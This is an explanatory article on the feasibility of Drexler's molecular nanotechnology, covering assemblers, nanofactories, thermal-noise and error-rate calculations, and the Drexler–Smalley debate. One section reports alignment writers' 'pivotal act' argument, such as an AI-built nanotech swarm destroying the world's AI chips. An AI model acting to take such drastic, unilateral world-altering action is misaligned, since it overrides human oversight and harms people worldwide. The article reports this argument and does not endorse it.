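# Whether molecular nanotechnology is feasible, and whether an aligned AI could use it

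## What molecular nanotechnology is, and what an aligned AI would use it for

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed technology for building complex objects with molecular machines that control where each chemical reaction happens. Nobody has built such machines, and scientists disagree about whether anybody could. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler described the idea in a 1981 journal article, popularized it in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, and worked through the physics in his 1992 technical book *Nanosystems*. Some writers on AI safety suppose that a very capable AI could develop the technology quickly, and that people with an AI they could trust might use the technology to end the danger from untrustworthy AIs.

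The word "nanotechnology" now mostly refers to a wider range of work. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US government's research programme, uses it for the understanding and control of matter at sizes between about 1 and 100 nanometres. (A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, the width of a few atoms.) This includes fine particles, thin coatings and the smallest features on computer chips. Drexler (2006) writes in *Engines of Creation 2.0* that researchers already working on such things found that interest in their work multiplied once they called it nanotechnology. He is a party to the dispute over the word, but the funding matches his account. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that reviewed the subject in 2015, counted more than $1.5 billion for the Initiative in that year's federal budget and found no focused effort towards Drexler's goal.

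Drexler wanted to combine the atomic precision of chemistry with the chip-maker's control over placement. This approach is called mechanosynthesis, chemistry in which mechanical positioning determines where and how bonds form. Chip plants put each feature where the designer wants it, but they handle atoms in bulk, so no two transistors have quite the same arrangement of atoms. Chemists routinely make vast numbers of identical molecules with every atom in place, but they rely on random thermal motion to bring the ingredients together, and they cannot easily pick out one bond among many similar ones on a large molecule.

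### The proposal of 1981

In *Molecular engineering*, Drexler (1981) started from the living cell. Every cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that join amino acids into proteins in the order specified by genetic instructions. Programmable construction at the molecular scale therefore already exists. A table in the paper paired parts of ordinary machinery with molecular counterparts in nature: struts with stiff protein fibres, motors with the rotary motor of a swimming bacterium, and clamps with the pocket in which an enzyme grips its target.

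His plan had two generations of machines. Engineers would first learn to design new proteins and use them to build machines that hold reactive molecules in chosen positions. Protein machines need water and moderate temperatures, which limits the chemistry they can do, so engineers would use them to build a second generation from compact solids with strong bonds in all three dimensions. These machines could work at reduced pressure and extreme temperatures, and could use highly reactive molecular fragments as ingredients. A development path is a sequence like this, in which people use each device to make the next.

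Drexler acknowledged that heat and radiation would inevitably cause some operations to produce something other than the intended structure. But he pointed out that some cells copy their DNA with about one mistake in 10¹¹ units, and that engineers often design systems to tolerate far higher failure rates.

The paper contains no design for a machine. Drexler argued explicitly by analogy, saying that nobody demands a formal proof that a clock could be made out of zirconium, because it would be so much like existing clocks. This is persuasive for the first generation, since cells are full of protein machines. It is weaker for the second, because no organism contains stiff, dry machinery that presses reactive fragments into place. Drexler replied that evolution can only reach what small steps lead to, and that if absence from nature proved impossibility, the wheel would be impossible too. This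 answers the objection, but the second generation still has no working example.

### From the assembler to the factory

The central device of *Engines of Creation* is the molecular assembler, a machine that positions reactive molecules so that they bond at chosen places. It resembles an industrial robot arm shrunk to less than a thousandth of a millimetre. The arm holds a molecular tool, which is a molecule in a known position that adds atoms to the workpiece or removes them. In a 1991 account for general readers, reprinted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), Drexler compared each tool to a single-shot stapler that the arm grips by a handle, uses to deliver a few atoms, and then swaps for a fresh one.

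The assemblers in Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* were small and mobile, and they could build more assemblers. They had to copy themselves because one microscopic arm would take longer than the age of the universe to make anything a person could hold. Self-copying also led to the book's most famous by-product, the fear of "grey goo", a swarm of runaway machines that consumes everything in order to multiply. Drexler wrote in 2006 that the book had explained why sensibly designed assemblers would depend on specially prepared materials and so be "useful but harmless". He also wrote that further study had shown the whole approach to be needlessly complex and inefficient.

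*Nanosystems*, which grew out of Drexler's doctoral thesis of 1991, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*, puts a factory in its place. The machines stay fixed, each does one job, and none can copy itself alone. Freitas and Merkle describe the layout:

- Small organic molecules enter in solution, and a sorting mechanism picks them out and orients them.
- Mill-like mechanisms, in which belts and rollers bring reactive molecules together, turn them into blocks up to about a thousandth of a millimetre across.
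- Arms join the blocks into larger blocks, larger and slower arms join those, and after ten stages in all a finished object of about a kilogram comes out.

Drexler later called this atomically precise manufacturing (APM), meaning factory-like production of large objects with every atom in its designed position. The factory is called a nanofactory. He would build it largely from diamondoid, which proponents use to mean any stiff, densely bonded solid similar to diamond. (Chemists use the same word for a particular family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons.) Stiffness matters because heat moves flexible parts further out of position than rigid ones.

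Drexler only partly replaced the assembler with the factory. Freitas and Merkle note that *Nanosystems* also describes a "minimal" assembler about 100 nanometres on a side, with roughly a hundred moving parts and twenty million atoms. It appears in the chapter on development paths, as a stepping stone rather than the goal. A nanofactory could also make another nanofactory, but Drexler no longer aimed for a tiny machine that carries everything it needs to reproduce itself.

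Drexler has disowned two other ideas that many people still attribute to him. The first is a machine that can build anything. He used the term "universal assembler" in a section heading in 1986, but *Engines* also says that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist", and he told Open Philanthropy's reviewers that APM involves no such machine. The second is building things by picking up atoms one at a time. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a fuller copy of the same review, quotes him from 2013 calling this a "technically inaccurate popularization". Chemical processes make atomically exact products without anyone handling individual atoms, and his proposed machines would likewise guide molecules that react with one another.

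These corrections matter because Richard Smalley, the Nobel-winning chemist who became Drexler's best-known opponent, aimed much of his criticism at ideas Drexler disowns. But the critics had some basis for attributing those ideas to Drexler. His 1986 book promised machines that would let people "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist", and readers can easily overlook the "almost". Drexler has since narrowed the mechanism and materials much more than his claims about what the technology could make. GiveWell reports his later view that nanofactories could make everything modern industry makes and more, from ingredients rich in common elements such as carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and silicon.

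### The performance targets

*Nanosystems* opens with a list of capabilities that Drexler judged "both physically possible and practically realizable", in the words that a 1999 review on Slashdot reproduces. Open Philanthropy repeats the list. These are the entries that matter most here:

| Capability | Target | In other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Positioning of reactive molecules | to about 0.1 nanometres | less than the length of a carbon–carbon bond in diamond |
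| Speed of mechanosynthesis | over 10⁶ operations per device per second | a million reactions a second at each device |
| Assembly of a 1 kg object | under 10⁴ seconds | under 2 hours 47 minutes |
| Doubling of the production equipment | under 10⁴ seconds | the same |
| Strength of large components | over 5 × 10¹⁰ pascals | roughly a hundred times structural steel |
| Computing | 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt | |

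A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ carbon atoms. A single device placing one atom at a time, a million times a second, would need more than a trillion years to build it. Finishing within 10⁴ seconds would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ such devices working at once. Nobody could build that many one after another, so the speed of the finished factory depends on machines that can build more machines. The doubling time is therefore the most important number in the table. If a one-kilogram factory could double every 10⁴ seconds, and had enough raw material, energy and cooling, thirty doublings would turn it into about a million tonnes of factory in three and a half days.

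Drexler's estimates of the copying time vary. Freitas and Merkle derive a time of about an hour from his 1992 design. In January 2015 he gave GiveWell a shorter figure. He reasoned that parts spaced a nanometre apart and moving at 10 centimetres a second would pass a device at 100 million a second. He cut that rate by a factor of a hundred to be cautious, and still concluded that a metre-scale factory could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds, given enough energy and cooling.

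All the entries on this list are calculations about machines that do not exist. Open Philanthropy's reviewers admitted that they did not fully understand the significance, or even the meaning, of many of them. The list is best read as Drexler's view of what known physics allows. It also sets the standard for the technology that alignment writers have in mind, since a version ten thousand times slower would take about three years to double and would be of little use for urgent work.

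### Why writers on AI alignment bring it in

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Writers who connect it to nanotechnology argue that the first group to build an aligned superhuman AI would have limited time to prevent a catastrophe. Such an AI would be better than the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work, and would reliably pursue what its operators intend, even when they cannot check its work. These writers expect other groups to build equally capable AIs soon afterward, some of them unaligned. The first group would then need, they argue, to carry out a "pivotal act", a single action, taken with the AI's help, that would end the period in which unsafe AI could cause catastrophe. Curing a disease would not count, because the other projects would continue. The act has to change what people across the world are physically able to do, and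 a small group without an army or a large industry has to be able to complete it before a rival finishes its AI.

Nanotechnology is the usual candidate because, on paper, it fits that description unusually well. A factory that copies itself turns a small start into a large effect within days. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most closely associated with the argument, often gives the example of nanomachines that destroy the world's advanced AI chips, though he says he would not actually choose that act. Other writers use nanotechnology only as a stand-in for any capability that would give a few people large physical effects fast. Proof that nanofactories cannot work would therefore rule out plans built on them, but the general argument would survive, though its defenders would need another example.

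### Four separate questions

Whether an aligned AI could use molecular nanotechnology in this way depends on four questions, and people often argue as if answering one settled the others.

**Does physics permit it?** Much of this question can be answered by calculation before anybody can build anything. People can calculate how far heat shakes a molecular arm, how often a reaction goes wrong, and how much energy the moving parts waste. Drexler uses the term "exploratory engineering" for working out from known physics what future devices could do. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences compared his work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket, published half a century before rockets reached space, and also to present-day studies of space elevators, which nobody has built.

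**Is there a development path?** We can't build a machine, even one that physics allows, if every way of making it requires tools that only a similar machine could make. Drexler has favoured a route that begins with proteins, DNA and other soft materials in water. Others prefer to start with the scanning probe microscope, whose extremely fine tip can image a surface and move atoms on it.

How much AI would speed up the development of molecular nanotechnology depends on how much of the remaining work is thinking, which a superhuman AI could do very fast, and how much is waiting for experiments to run. The wait could be short if the known laws of physics are enough to design the machines in simulation, but AI would help less if each step produces surprises that only show up in the laboratory.

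A plan that relies on molecular nanotechnology has to meet a much stricter standard than showing that the technology is possible. The technology has to arrive before a rival's AI is ready, and the plan's operators need good reason to trust designs they may be unable to check. Someone could think nanofactories are possible, and expect AI to bring them much closer, and still refuse to stake anything on their arriving in time.

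## Positioning molecules against thermal motion

Any machine that builds with molecules has to position them despite thermal motion. At room temperature every atom in a solid vibrates constantly, so an arm can keep a molecule near a chosen spot but never exactly on it. Freitas and Merkle, proponents of assemblers, recount that early critics thought thermal noise or quantum effects ruled out molecular machines of any kind. These objections lost ground once people pointed out that living cells are full of molecular machines.

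That reply does not cover Drexler's second-generation machines, which would press highly reactive fragments against surfaces with many similar bonding sites. A reaction happens at the right site only if the jitter is small compared with the distance to the next reactive site. Physicists can calculate the size of the jitter.

### How far heat moves a part

The holder acts like a spring. If the molecule moves a distance x from its intended position, the holder pulls it back with a force kₛx, where kₛ is the holder's stiffness in newtons per metre (N/m). With a stiffness of 10 N/m, pushing the molecule 0.1 nanometres off target takes a billionth of a newton.

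A spring displaced by x stores an energy of ½kₛx². Statistical physics tells us how much energy heat puts there on average: ½kT for each direction of movement, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Setting the two equal gives

σ² = kT/kₛ

where σ is the standard deviation of the molecule's position, the usual measure of spread. The positions follow a bell curve, because the probability of finding the molecule at a distance x falls off as exp(−kₛx²/2kT). Small departures are constant and large ones are extremely rare.

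At room temperature, kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Scanning probe microscopes can hold things with a stiffness of about 10 N/m or more, according to the unsigned essay *Biotechnology as a route to nanotechnology* (2010). At 10 N/m, the formula gives a spread of about 0.020 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the length of a carbon–carbon bond (0.154 nanometres). Cooling to 4 kelvin, close to the temperature of liquid helium, reduces the spread only to about 0.0023 nanometres, because the spread is proportional to the square root of the temperature.

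Soft holders position molecules far less precisely. Optical tweezers, which trap an object in a focused beam of light, have a stiffness of about 10⁻⁴ N/m, and another unsigned essay, *positional assembly of biotechnology as* (2010), estimates the resulting uncertainty in position at about 6 nanometres, or roughly forty bond lengths. Proteins fall in between. Atoms in the well-ordered parts of a folded protein typically move by 0.05 to 0.1 nanometres, as if each were held by a spring with a stiffness of 0.4 to 1.7 N/m.

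Enzymes manage despite this because, as the same essay points out, an enzyme can bind two molecules and so position them relative to each other. Both sit in the same small pocket, so much of the protein's flexing moves them together. An arm that reaches over from a separate support lacks this advantage, so it has to be stiff.

How stiff depends on the distance to the nearest wrong site. Neighbouring atoms on one common face of diamond are about 0.25 nanometres apart. Suppose that a tool aimed at one of them reacts with whichever is closer at the moment of contact. It then makes a mistake if it strays more than half the spacing towards the neighbour, and the bell curve gives the odds:

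| Stiffness of the holder | Spread at room temperature | Chance of being closer to the neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 N/m | 0.064 nm | 1 in 40 |
| 5 N/m | 0.029 nm | 6 in a million |
| 10 N/m | 0.020 nm | 3 in 10 billion |
| 20 N/m | 0.014 nm | 1 in 10¹⁸ |

Doubling the stiffness from 10 to 20 N/m cuts the error rate by a factor of several hundred million. This sensitivity is central to the physical case for assemblers, because a designer can make misplacements far rarer with a modest increase in stiffness. But an arm half as stiff as its designer calculated would miss at least thousands of times more often.

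The table optimistically assumes that each reaction has only one chance to go wrong. An arm made of a few million carbon atoms on a 10 N/m spring would vibrate nearly two billion times a second, or about 2,000 times in the microsecond that Drexler's target allows for each operation. If the bond could form at any point in that microsecond, the error rate might be up to 2,000 times higher than the table shows. A device designed to err once in 10¹⁵ operations would need to be about a fifth stiffer to compensate.

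Reactive sites also attract each other. If the attraction grows faster than the spring's restoring force as the sites get closer, the tool jumps into contact. People who use scanning probe microscopes know this problem well, and preventing it can require a stiffer holder than limiting thermal motion does.

For parts of this size, quantum uncertainty in position, which remains even at absolute zero, matters much less than thermal motion. The encyclopedia AccessScience describes thermal vibration as overwhelmingly more important for nanomechanical parts at room temperature. For the arm above, the quantum spread is around a hundredth of the thermal spread. The exceptions are very light parts and very cold ones. A single carbon atom on a 10 N/m spring has a quantum spread of about 0.011 nanometres, so the classical formula would badly understate its motion at 4 kelvin.

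### From a spring to an arm

A real arm is a chain of parts, and each of them flexes. Freitas and Merkle stress that designers must watch the stiffness of everything in the mechanical loop from the tool tip, through the arm and its base, and back to the workpiece. The contributions to σ² add up along the chain. Ten parts in a row, each with a stiffness of 100 N/m, are together only as stiff as a single 10 N/m spring. The last few atoms at the tip also contribute, and chemical bonds bend more easily than they stretch.

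The arm that Drexler designed in *Nanosystems* is about 100 nanometres long and 30 nanometres thick. Freitas and Merkle count 49 parts and about 4 million atoms in it, excluding the base. A solid diamond rod of those dimensions, fixed at one end, would have a sideways stiffness of about 120 N/m at its tip. If the rod were made from a material as stiff as a typical protein, its stiffness would be about 0.4 N/m, and thermal motion would move its tip by about 0.11 nanometres. This is why Drexler wanted to move from proteins to diamondoid.

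His arm would be softer than the solid rod, because it has telescoping sections and joints, and because 4 million carbon atoms packed as diamond would fill only about a third of its volume. The rod's 120 N/m still leaves a margin above the 10 or 20 N/m in the table. Smaller arms would have less margin. Shrinking a rod to a tenth of its size in every dimension also reduces its bending stiffness to a tenth, so even a solid diamond rod 10 nanometres long would only just reach 12 N/m.

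### Right place, wrong reaction

A tool can arrive exactly where it should and still make the wrong product. It might bond at the wrong angle, pull an atom out of the workpiece instead of adding one, or leave with the atoms it was supposed to deliver. Here the important quantity is energy. If a wrong outcome costs ΔE more energy than the right one, heat produces it at a rate of roughly

exp(−ΔE/kT)

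relative to the right one. Chemists often measure such energies in electronvolts (eV), and a single carbon–carbon bond is worth about 3.6 eV. At room temperature kT is about 0.026 eV, so each additional 0.06 eV makes the wrong outcome ten times rarer. An error rate of 10⁻⁸ needs a gap of about 0.48 eV, and 10⁻¹⁵ needs about 0.9 eV. That is a quarter of the energy of one carbon–carbon bond, which is not an outlandish amount for a chemical reaction.

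Holding the tool stiffly can create an energy difference between the right and wrong sites where chemistry provides none. Two hydrogen atoms on a flat diamond surface may be chemically identical, so a reagent in solution would react with either one equally readily. An arm positioned over one atom, however, has to bend to reach the other. At a stiffness of 10 N/m, bending by the length of a carbon–carbon bond takes about 0.74 eV. Positioning errors can therefore be treated as energy errors, and the designer can use stiffness to suppress those that involve movement, though it does little to prevent a wrong reaction at the right site.

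The exponential estimate may fail because it assumes a system in equilibrium, where the molecules have time to move between the possible outcomes and settle into the more likely one. Many of the reactions Drexler has in mind are effectively irreversible, because the bond stays once it forms. The likelihood of each outcome then depends on the difference between the energy barriers leading to them. A wrong product can be much less stable than the right one and still form often if its barrier is low.

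The chemist also has to know what the competing reactions are. Each one adds to the error rate, and an overlooked reaction with a gap of 0.3 eV would cause an error about once in 100,000 operations, however well the others were suppressed. The energies of the known reactions also have to be accurate. A mistake of 0.1 eV in a calculated gap changes the predicted error rate by a factor of nearly 50, and mistakes of that size are common in the approximate quantum calculations used for large systems. A designer can allow for this by requiring a wider gap than the target error rate demands, but only for reactions that have one.

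### The error rates claimed in *Nanosystems*

Freitas and Merkle report Drexler's calculation for an arm aiming a fragment at one end of a carbon–carbon double bond. At room temperature and in a vacuum, the arm might be stiff enough to limit errors to one in 10¹⁵ attempts. They give a much weaker requirement, at most one error in 10⁸ operations, for the "minimal" assembler that Drexler proposed as a stepping stone.

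The double bond is a demanding test because its two ends are only about 0.13 nanometres apart. The stiffness required depends on how close the fragment must come to the wrong end before it reacts there. If it has to travel the whole distance, about 15 N/m is enough for an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵. If it reacts with whichever end is nearer, as in the table above, the requirement rises to nearly 60 N/m. Both values are below the stiffness of the solid diamond rod, so the claim doesn't conflict with basic physics. But the fourfold difference comes entirely from the details of one reaction, which we can't work out from general arguments about thermal noise.

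Some kinds of damage don't depend on how firmly the arm holds its tool. *Nanosystems* separately covers bonds that break under heat and stress, damage from light, and damage from ionizing radiation. Impurities also cause errors, because an arm can position the wrong molecule perfectly. Freitas and Merkle expect that, as designs grow, the first concern would be the sites that take in raw material, which need a supply that is very pure by present standards. They propose using a cascade of sorting stages, an idea from Drexler. If each stage lets through one in a hundred of the contaminants that reach it, a supply with one bad molecule in 100,000 would need five stages to get down to one in 10¹⁵.

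### How errors add up

Low error rates matter because a machine has many parts. If each operation goes wrong with probability ε, and one mistake anywhere ruins the product, the chance of getting through N operations without a mistake is

(1 − ε)ᴺ

which for small ε is close to exp(−Nε). A process that succeeds 93% of the time sounds good. It completes ten steps in a row 48% of the time, fifty steps less than 3% of the time, and a hundred steps about once in 1,400 attempts.

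At one error per million operations, a product that takes 100,000 operations comes out perfect about 90% of the time, and one that takes a million operations comes out perfect 37% of the time. The minimal assembler has about 20 million atoms. If each atom took one operation, that error rate would give a perfect copy about twice in a billion attempts, while Drexler's error rate of 10⁻⁸ would give a perfect copy 82% of the time. Freitas and Merkle set a stricter goal for early assemblers, that each round of copying should have at least a 99% chance of success. For 20 million operations, that requires an error rate of about one in two billion.

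At any error rate in this range, a large object would contain defects. A kilogram of diamond built one atom per operation, with an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵, would contain about 50 billion misplaced atoms. That may be acceptable in a solid block, where a stray defect does little harm, but it would be a problem in a machine that depended on every one of its parts.

### Checking, discarding and spare parts

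Both cells and manufacturers in other industries use imperfect processes. The US National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) discusses errors in self-assembly, in which parts find each other through random motion. Simple self-assembly has no mechanism for correcting errors, so beyond some level of complexity almost none of the products work. The report lists two ways around this. Constraining how the parts can move, as a stiff arm does, reduces mistakes at each step. Sorting and purifying the intermediate products gives the next stage a supply of good parts.

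The second remedy can be very powerful. Suppose a product needs a million operations, and one operation in 10,000 goes wrong. If the factory built the product in one go, the chance of success would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. If it instead made 10,000 blocks of 100 operations each, about 99% of the blocks would be good. Testing every block and throwing away the bad ones would waste about 1% of the output and leave only the much smaller risk of an error in joining the good blocks.

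This shifts the demand for accuracy from building to testing. If the test misses one bad block in a thousand, the finished product has about a 10% chance of containing one. Testing also has to be possible. Cells copy DNA so accurately partly because the copying enzyme checks its latest addition and can remove it, and because repair enzymes later compare the new strand with the old one. A diamondoid block has no second strand for comparison. *Nanosystems* includes a section on mechanical measuring devices that would distinguish shapes and positions, and repeat their measurements for reliability, but nobody has built these devices either.

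Correcting each mistake as it happens would waste less work than discarding the block, but it is harder. At 93% success, a machine that could detect and undo every failure would need only about 8% more attempts than one that never failed. Removing a misplaced atom held by strong covalent bonds may take several electronvolts, and it requires its own tool and reaction.

Designers can also include spare parts. If either of two devices can do a job, and each fails one time in 10,000, both fail only once in 100 million, as long as the failures are independent. A shared cause, such as a batch of impure raw material, would make joint failures more likely. *Nanosystems* also discusses fail-stop systems, in which a faulty device halts instead of passing on bad parts. Freitas and Merkle argue that separate self-copying assemblers are more clearly fault-tolerant than a factory, because losing one has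 little effect on the others. The factory design, which Drexler now prefers for other reasons, depends more heavily on redundancy.

A system with good testing and small blocks doesn't need an error rate as low as 10⁻¹⁵, and might work with one error in 10,000 steps. The chemistry still has to be reliable, because at 93% success per step, a system building 100-step blocks would throw away about 1,400 for every one it kept.

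### What the calculation settles

The thermal-noise formula is standard physics. Together with the known stiffness of diamond, it shows that heat at room temperature doesn't prevent an arm 100 nanometres long from holding a molecule to within a small fraction of a bond length, so thermal noise alone is not a valid reason to reject assemblers. Freitas's *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999) claims a precision of at least about 0.1 nanometres for rigid positioning devices working in a vacuum. With a stiffness of 10 N/m, the tip would stray further than that in any one direction only about one time in a million.

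The error rates are less certain because they depend on chemistry as well as mechanics. In a 2015 conversation, according to notes published by Open Philanthropy, Drexler said the aim of *Nanosystems* was to show that a range of manufacturing systems is feasible in principle. The National Research Council's committee accepted that he had offered technical arguments for very low error rates, but concluded that the error rates such systems could eventually attain "cannot be reliably predicted at this time" (quoted by Open Philanthropy).

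The committee's caution is reasonable. The stiffness of a diamond rod is a measured property of a known material, but the energy gap between the right reaction and the closest wrong one depends on the particular tool, surface and approach. A full assembler would need a set of tools that all have wide enough gaps. Each tool also has to release what it delivers, and something has to recharge it for the next operation. Freitas and Merkle are right that a single workable design would prove feasibility, whereas a proof of impossibility would have to exclude every design. But a design for a stiff arm is only part of a proof of feasibility, and they acknowledge at the start of their website's list of *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories* that many technical problems must be solved to demonstrate the rest.

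## The Drexler–Smalley exchange

The chemist Richard Smalley made the best-known attack on assemblers, which concerned bonding rather than heat. He shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, closed cages of carbon atoms, and was a leading campaigner for a national nanotechnology programme in the United States. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in September 2001, he argued that Drexler's machines would never exist. Drexler and seven colleagues published a rebuttal the same year, and he and Smalley continued the dispute in letters in 2003.

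### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley criticized the idea of a tiny robot that builds objects atom by atom, placing perhaps a billion atoms a second. Finney (2001), in *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*, typed out the main passages of Smalley's argument for a mailing list. Smalley writes that the electrons holding atoms together respond to the position and identity of every atom nearby, rather than belonging to one bond at a time. An arm that pushes a new atom into place therefore disturbs the atoms already there. To be sure of the result, the robot would have to control those atoms too, with another arm for each.

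Smalley's first objection, which he called the fat fingers problem, was that the arms would not fit. He put the reacting region at about a nanometre on a side, and Freitas and Merkle quote his estimate that 5 to 15 atoms move there at once. Arms are made of atoms too, so they can only be so thin, and a dozen of them cannot fit around a space that small. His second objection, the sticky fingers problem, was that the atoms of the arm would bond to the atom it carried, so the arm would often be unable to release it in the right place. Both names were already a few years old, having appeared in a 1997 Los Angeles Times interview, *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*.

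The fat fingers argument proves impossibility only if a reaction needs something to hold each atom separately to go right. But when two molecules react in a flask, nothing holds the atoms around the new bond. They stay attached to their neighbours and move according to the forces between them. Smalley himself wrote that atoms move so as to minimize the free energy of their surroundings (free energy is the quantity that falls in any process that happens on its own at constant temperature). If the intended product has lower free energy than the starting molecules, and no competing product is easier to reach, the atoms will form it without extra arms to hold them.

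Foresight Institute's *IMM responds to critics in Scientific American* records that the 2001 rebuttal came from the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, where Drexler was a research fellow. Freitas and Merkle were two of the rebuttal's eight authors, and they made the case again in their 2004 book. They point out that many reactions involve only two reactants, so one can sit on a surface while a single tool brings the other. Ho and Lee had already made a bond this way with a scanning tunnelling microscope. If crowding were still a problem, chemists could make parts of 10 to 100 atoms in bulk by ordinary methods, and the arm would only have to join them.

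Smalley's objection is partly correct. Tools and the atoms already on the workpiece take up space, so a tool won't be able to reach some sites. The problem gets worse when several tools have to meet at one place, and Merkle had proposed reactions that use as many as four reactants on tool tips. Smalley was also right that bonding depends on the surroundings. A reaction that works in the middle of a flat surface may fail at an edge, so designers have to check each kind of site. These problems limit what an assembler could build, but they are far from showing that one is impossible.

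The sticky fingers argument required an equally sweeping premise, that every tool capable of carrying an atom or molecule would hold it more tightly than any workpiece could. Smalley wrote only that release would "often" be impossible, but he concluded that the problem was fundamental and unavoidable. Freitas and Merkle replied that the failure of some reactions is little evidence that others would fail. They also pointed to the ribosome, which doesn't get stuck to the amino acids it joins.

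A ribosome works with soft molecules in water, so it shows only that release is possible under those conditions. For diamond, proponents cited a calculation that Walch and Merkle published in 1998. Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?* describes the reaction, in which a tool carries a carbon atom attached by a double bond. A double bond consists of a sigma bond along the line between the atoms and a weaker pi bond that exists only while the two ends are correctly aligned.

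1. The tool brings its carbon atom down onto a pair of bonded atoms on a diamond surface. The carbon bonds to the pair, with no energy barrier in the way.
2. The tool twists through 90 degrees, which ruins the alignment and breaks the pi bond.
3. The tool pulls away. The remaining sigma bond breaks, and the carbon atom stays on the surface.

The twist solves the release problem. It removes roughly two-fifths of the double bond's strength, so the tool holds the atom firmly as it approaches the surface and less firmly as it withdraws. If the calculation is right, a designer can adjust the stickiness. But the calculation covers only one step at one kind of site. The atom left behind can still form more bonds and could react with whatever comes near, and the tool needs a fresh carbon atom before it can work again. Nobody had carried out the reaction in a laboratory by 2003, and most experiments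 on bond-making and release on such surfaces came later.

### The open letters

On 16 April 2003 Drexler published an open letter to Smalley and sent copies to several dozen researchers, decision makers and journalists. He accused Smalley of attacking a straw man, saying he had never proposed to manipulate individual atoms. He argued that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without "Smalley fingers" and that his assemblers would not have them either. He asked Smalley to support an independent scientific review, and reminded him that Smalley himself had said scientists who call something impossible are "probably wrong".

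Smalley promised a reply within weeks. When none had come by July, Drexler (2003) wrote again in *Toward closure* and compared three of Smalley's public statements. In 1999 Smalley had told the Senate that people would learn to build things "one atom at a time". In 2001 he had written that putting every atom in its place would take "magic fingers". In March 2003 he had told the president's science advisers that the ultimate nanotechnology builds one atom at a time, with molecular perfection. Drexler asked whether Smalley was withdrawing the 2001 statement with the 2003 one.

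The three statements conflict less than he suggested. A chemist can believe that people will learn to make products with every atom in place and still deny that a robot arm could place the atoms. Drexler drew the same distinction between controlling where atoms end up and handling them one by one. But he also blurred it in his second letter, where he described his goal as "building with atom-by-atom control" and explained only later what he meant. Both men used a phrase that fitted either idea, which helps explain why readers found the dispute hard to follow.

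### Enzymes and water

*Chemical & Engineering News*, the American Chemical Society's magazine, printed the full exchange on 1 December 2003. In *Nanotechnology*, Baum (2003) introduced its four parts: Drexler's April letter, Smalley's reply, Drexler's answer and Smalley's closing letter.

In a friendly first letter, Smalley apologized for any misrepresentation and said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had led him into nanotechnology. He welcomed what he took to be Drexler's agreement that fingers could not place single atoms, and argued that placing whole molecules would be even harder, since each contains several atoms that might move out of place. Drexler later answered, correctly, that atoms are "sticky", so they stay bonded to their neighbours and need nothing else to hold them.

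Smalley then changed his argument. If assemblers did not use fingers, he supposed that they must use something like enzymes, which he agreed can do precise chemistry. But he asked where the enzymes would come from, how the robot would choose the right one and hold it properly, and how it would detect damage and correct mistakes. His larger objection was that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so they cannot build anything that is chemically unstable in it. He added that living things do not make silicon crystals, steel, copper, aluminium or titanium, and that without such materials a self-copying robot could not make a radio or a laser.

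Smalley therefore argued that an assembler working in water could make little beyond what organisms make, while one working without water would need "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries". He asked which liquid would replace water, or whether Drexler really expected enzyme-like chemistry from dry surfaces in a vacuum.

Smalley had misread the comparison. Drexler had written that assemblers resemble enzymes in having no fingers, which does not imply that they contain enzymes. The water rule was also too simple. Copper is stable in water, so instability in water cannot explain why cells don't make copper wire. The objection is stronger when applied to the intermediate steps. Diamond, which is missing from Smalley's list, is also stable in water, but the bare reactive fragments that Drexler wanted to build it from would react with the water before they reached the workpiece.

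Drexler had accepted this form of the objection since 1981, and it is why his plan moved on from protein machines to dry ones. Smalley's dilemma challenges that move, for which living cells offer no precedent, but not the protein machines themselves.

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, disputed Smalley's premise that enzymes need water. Zaks and Klibanov had reported in 1984 that many enzymes also work in organic solvents without water, and a few, such as lipase and alcohol dehydrogenase, can act on vapours with no liquid present. Smalley's claim was therefore false as a statement about all known enzymes. This gives Drexler's case only limited support, though, because cells made those enzymes in water, and an enzyme that works in a dry solvent still cannot build a crystal of silicon.

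A later forum post, *grey goo is unlikely*, defends the need for water on mechanical grounds. It argues that without liquid, the components inside a self-copying robot would clump together, because electrostatic and similar attractions are proportionately stronger at small sizes. This is a serious problem for loose parts in a mobile robot, but in a factory, frames and bearings keep the parts in place, so the attraction is a load the designer has to allow for.

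### Chemistry without a solvent

Drexler answered Smalley's question about liquids by saying his factories would use none. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring reactive molecules together at chosen sites, a process he called machine-phase chemistry. He said the factories would also contain no enzymes, cells or roaming robots.

Drexler argued that mechanical guidance could also do the work of a solvent and a catalyst. A tool could hold two reactants in the best alignment while their vibrations made them collide more than a trillion times a second. Chemical groups fixed beside the reactive one could imitate the effect of a solvent or an enzyme's pocket. Keeping other molecules away would prevent most side reactions. With suitable reactants, he wrote, the devices could reach the speed he had targeted in *Nanosystems* and be as reliable as the switching of a computer's digital circuits.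 If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would change the reactants or their position, or choose a different product to make.

Drexler pointed out that chemists already make silicon and diamond without enzymes. One method is chemical vapour deposition, in which gases react on a hot surface and leave a solid film. This is a good reply to Smalley's remark about chemistry that has eluded us for centuries, because the chip industry depends on dry chemistry of this kind. But the gases react wherever they land on the surface, while Drexler wanted the same sort of reaction at one chosen site at a time.

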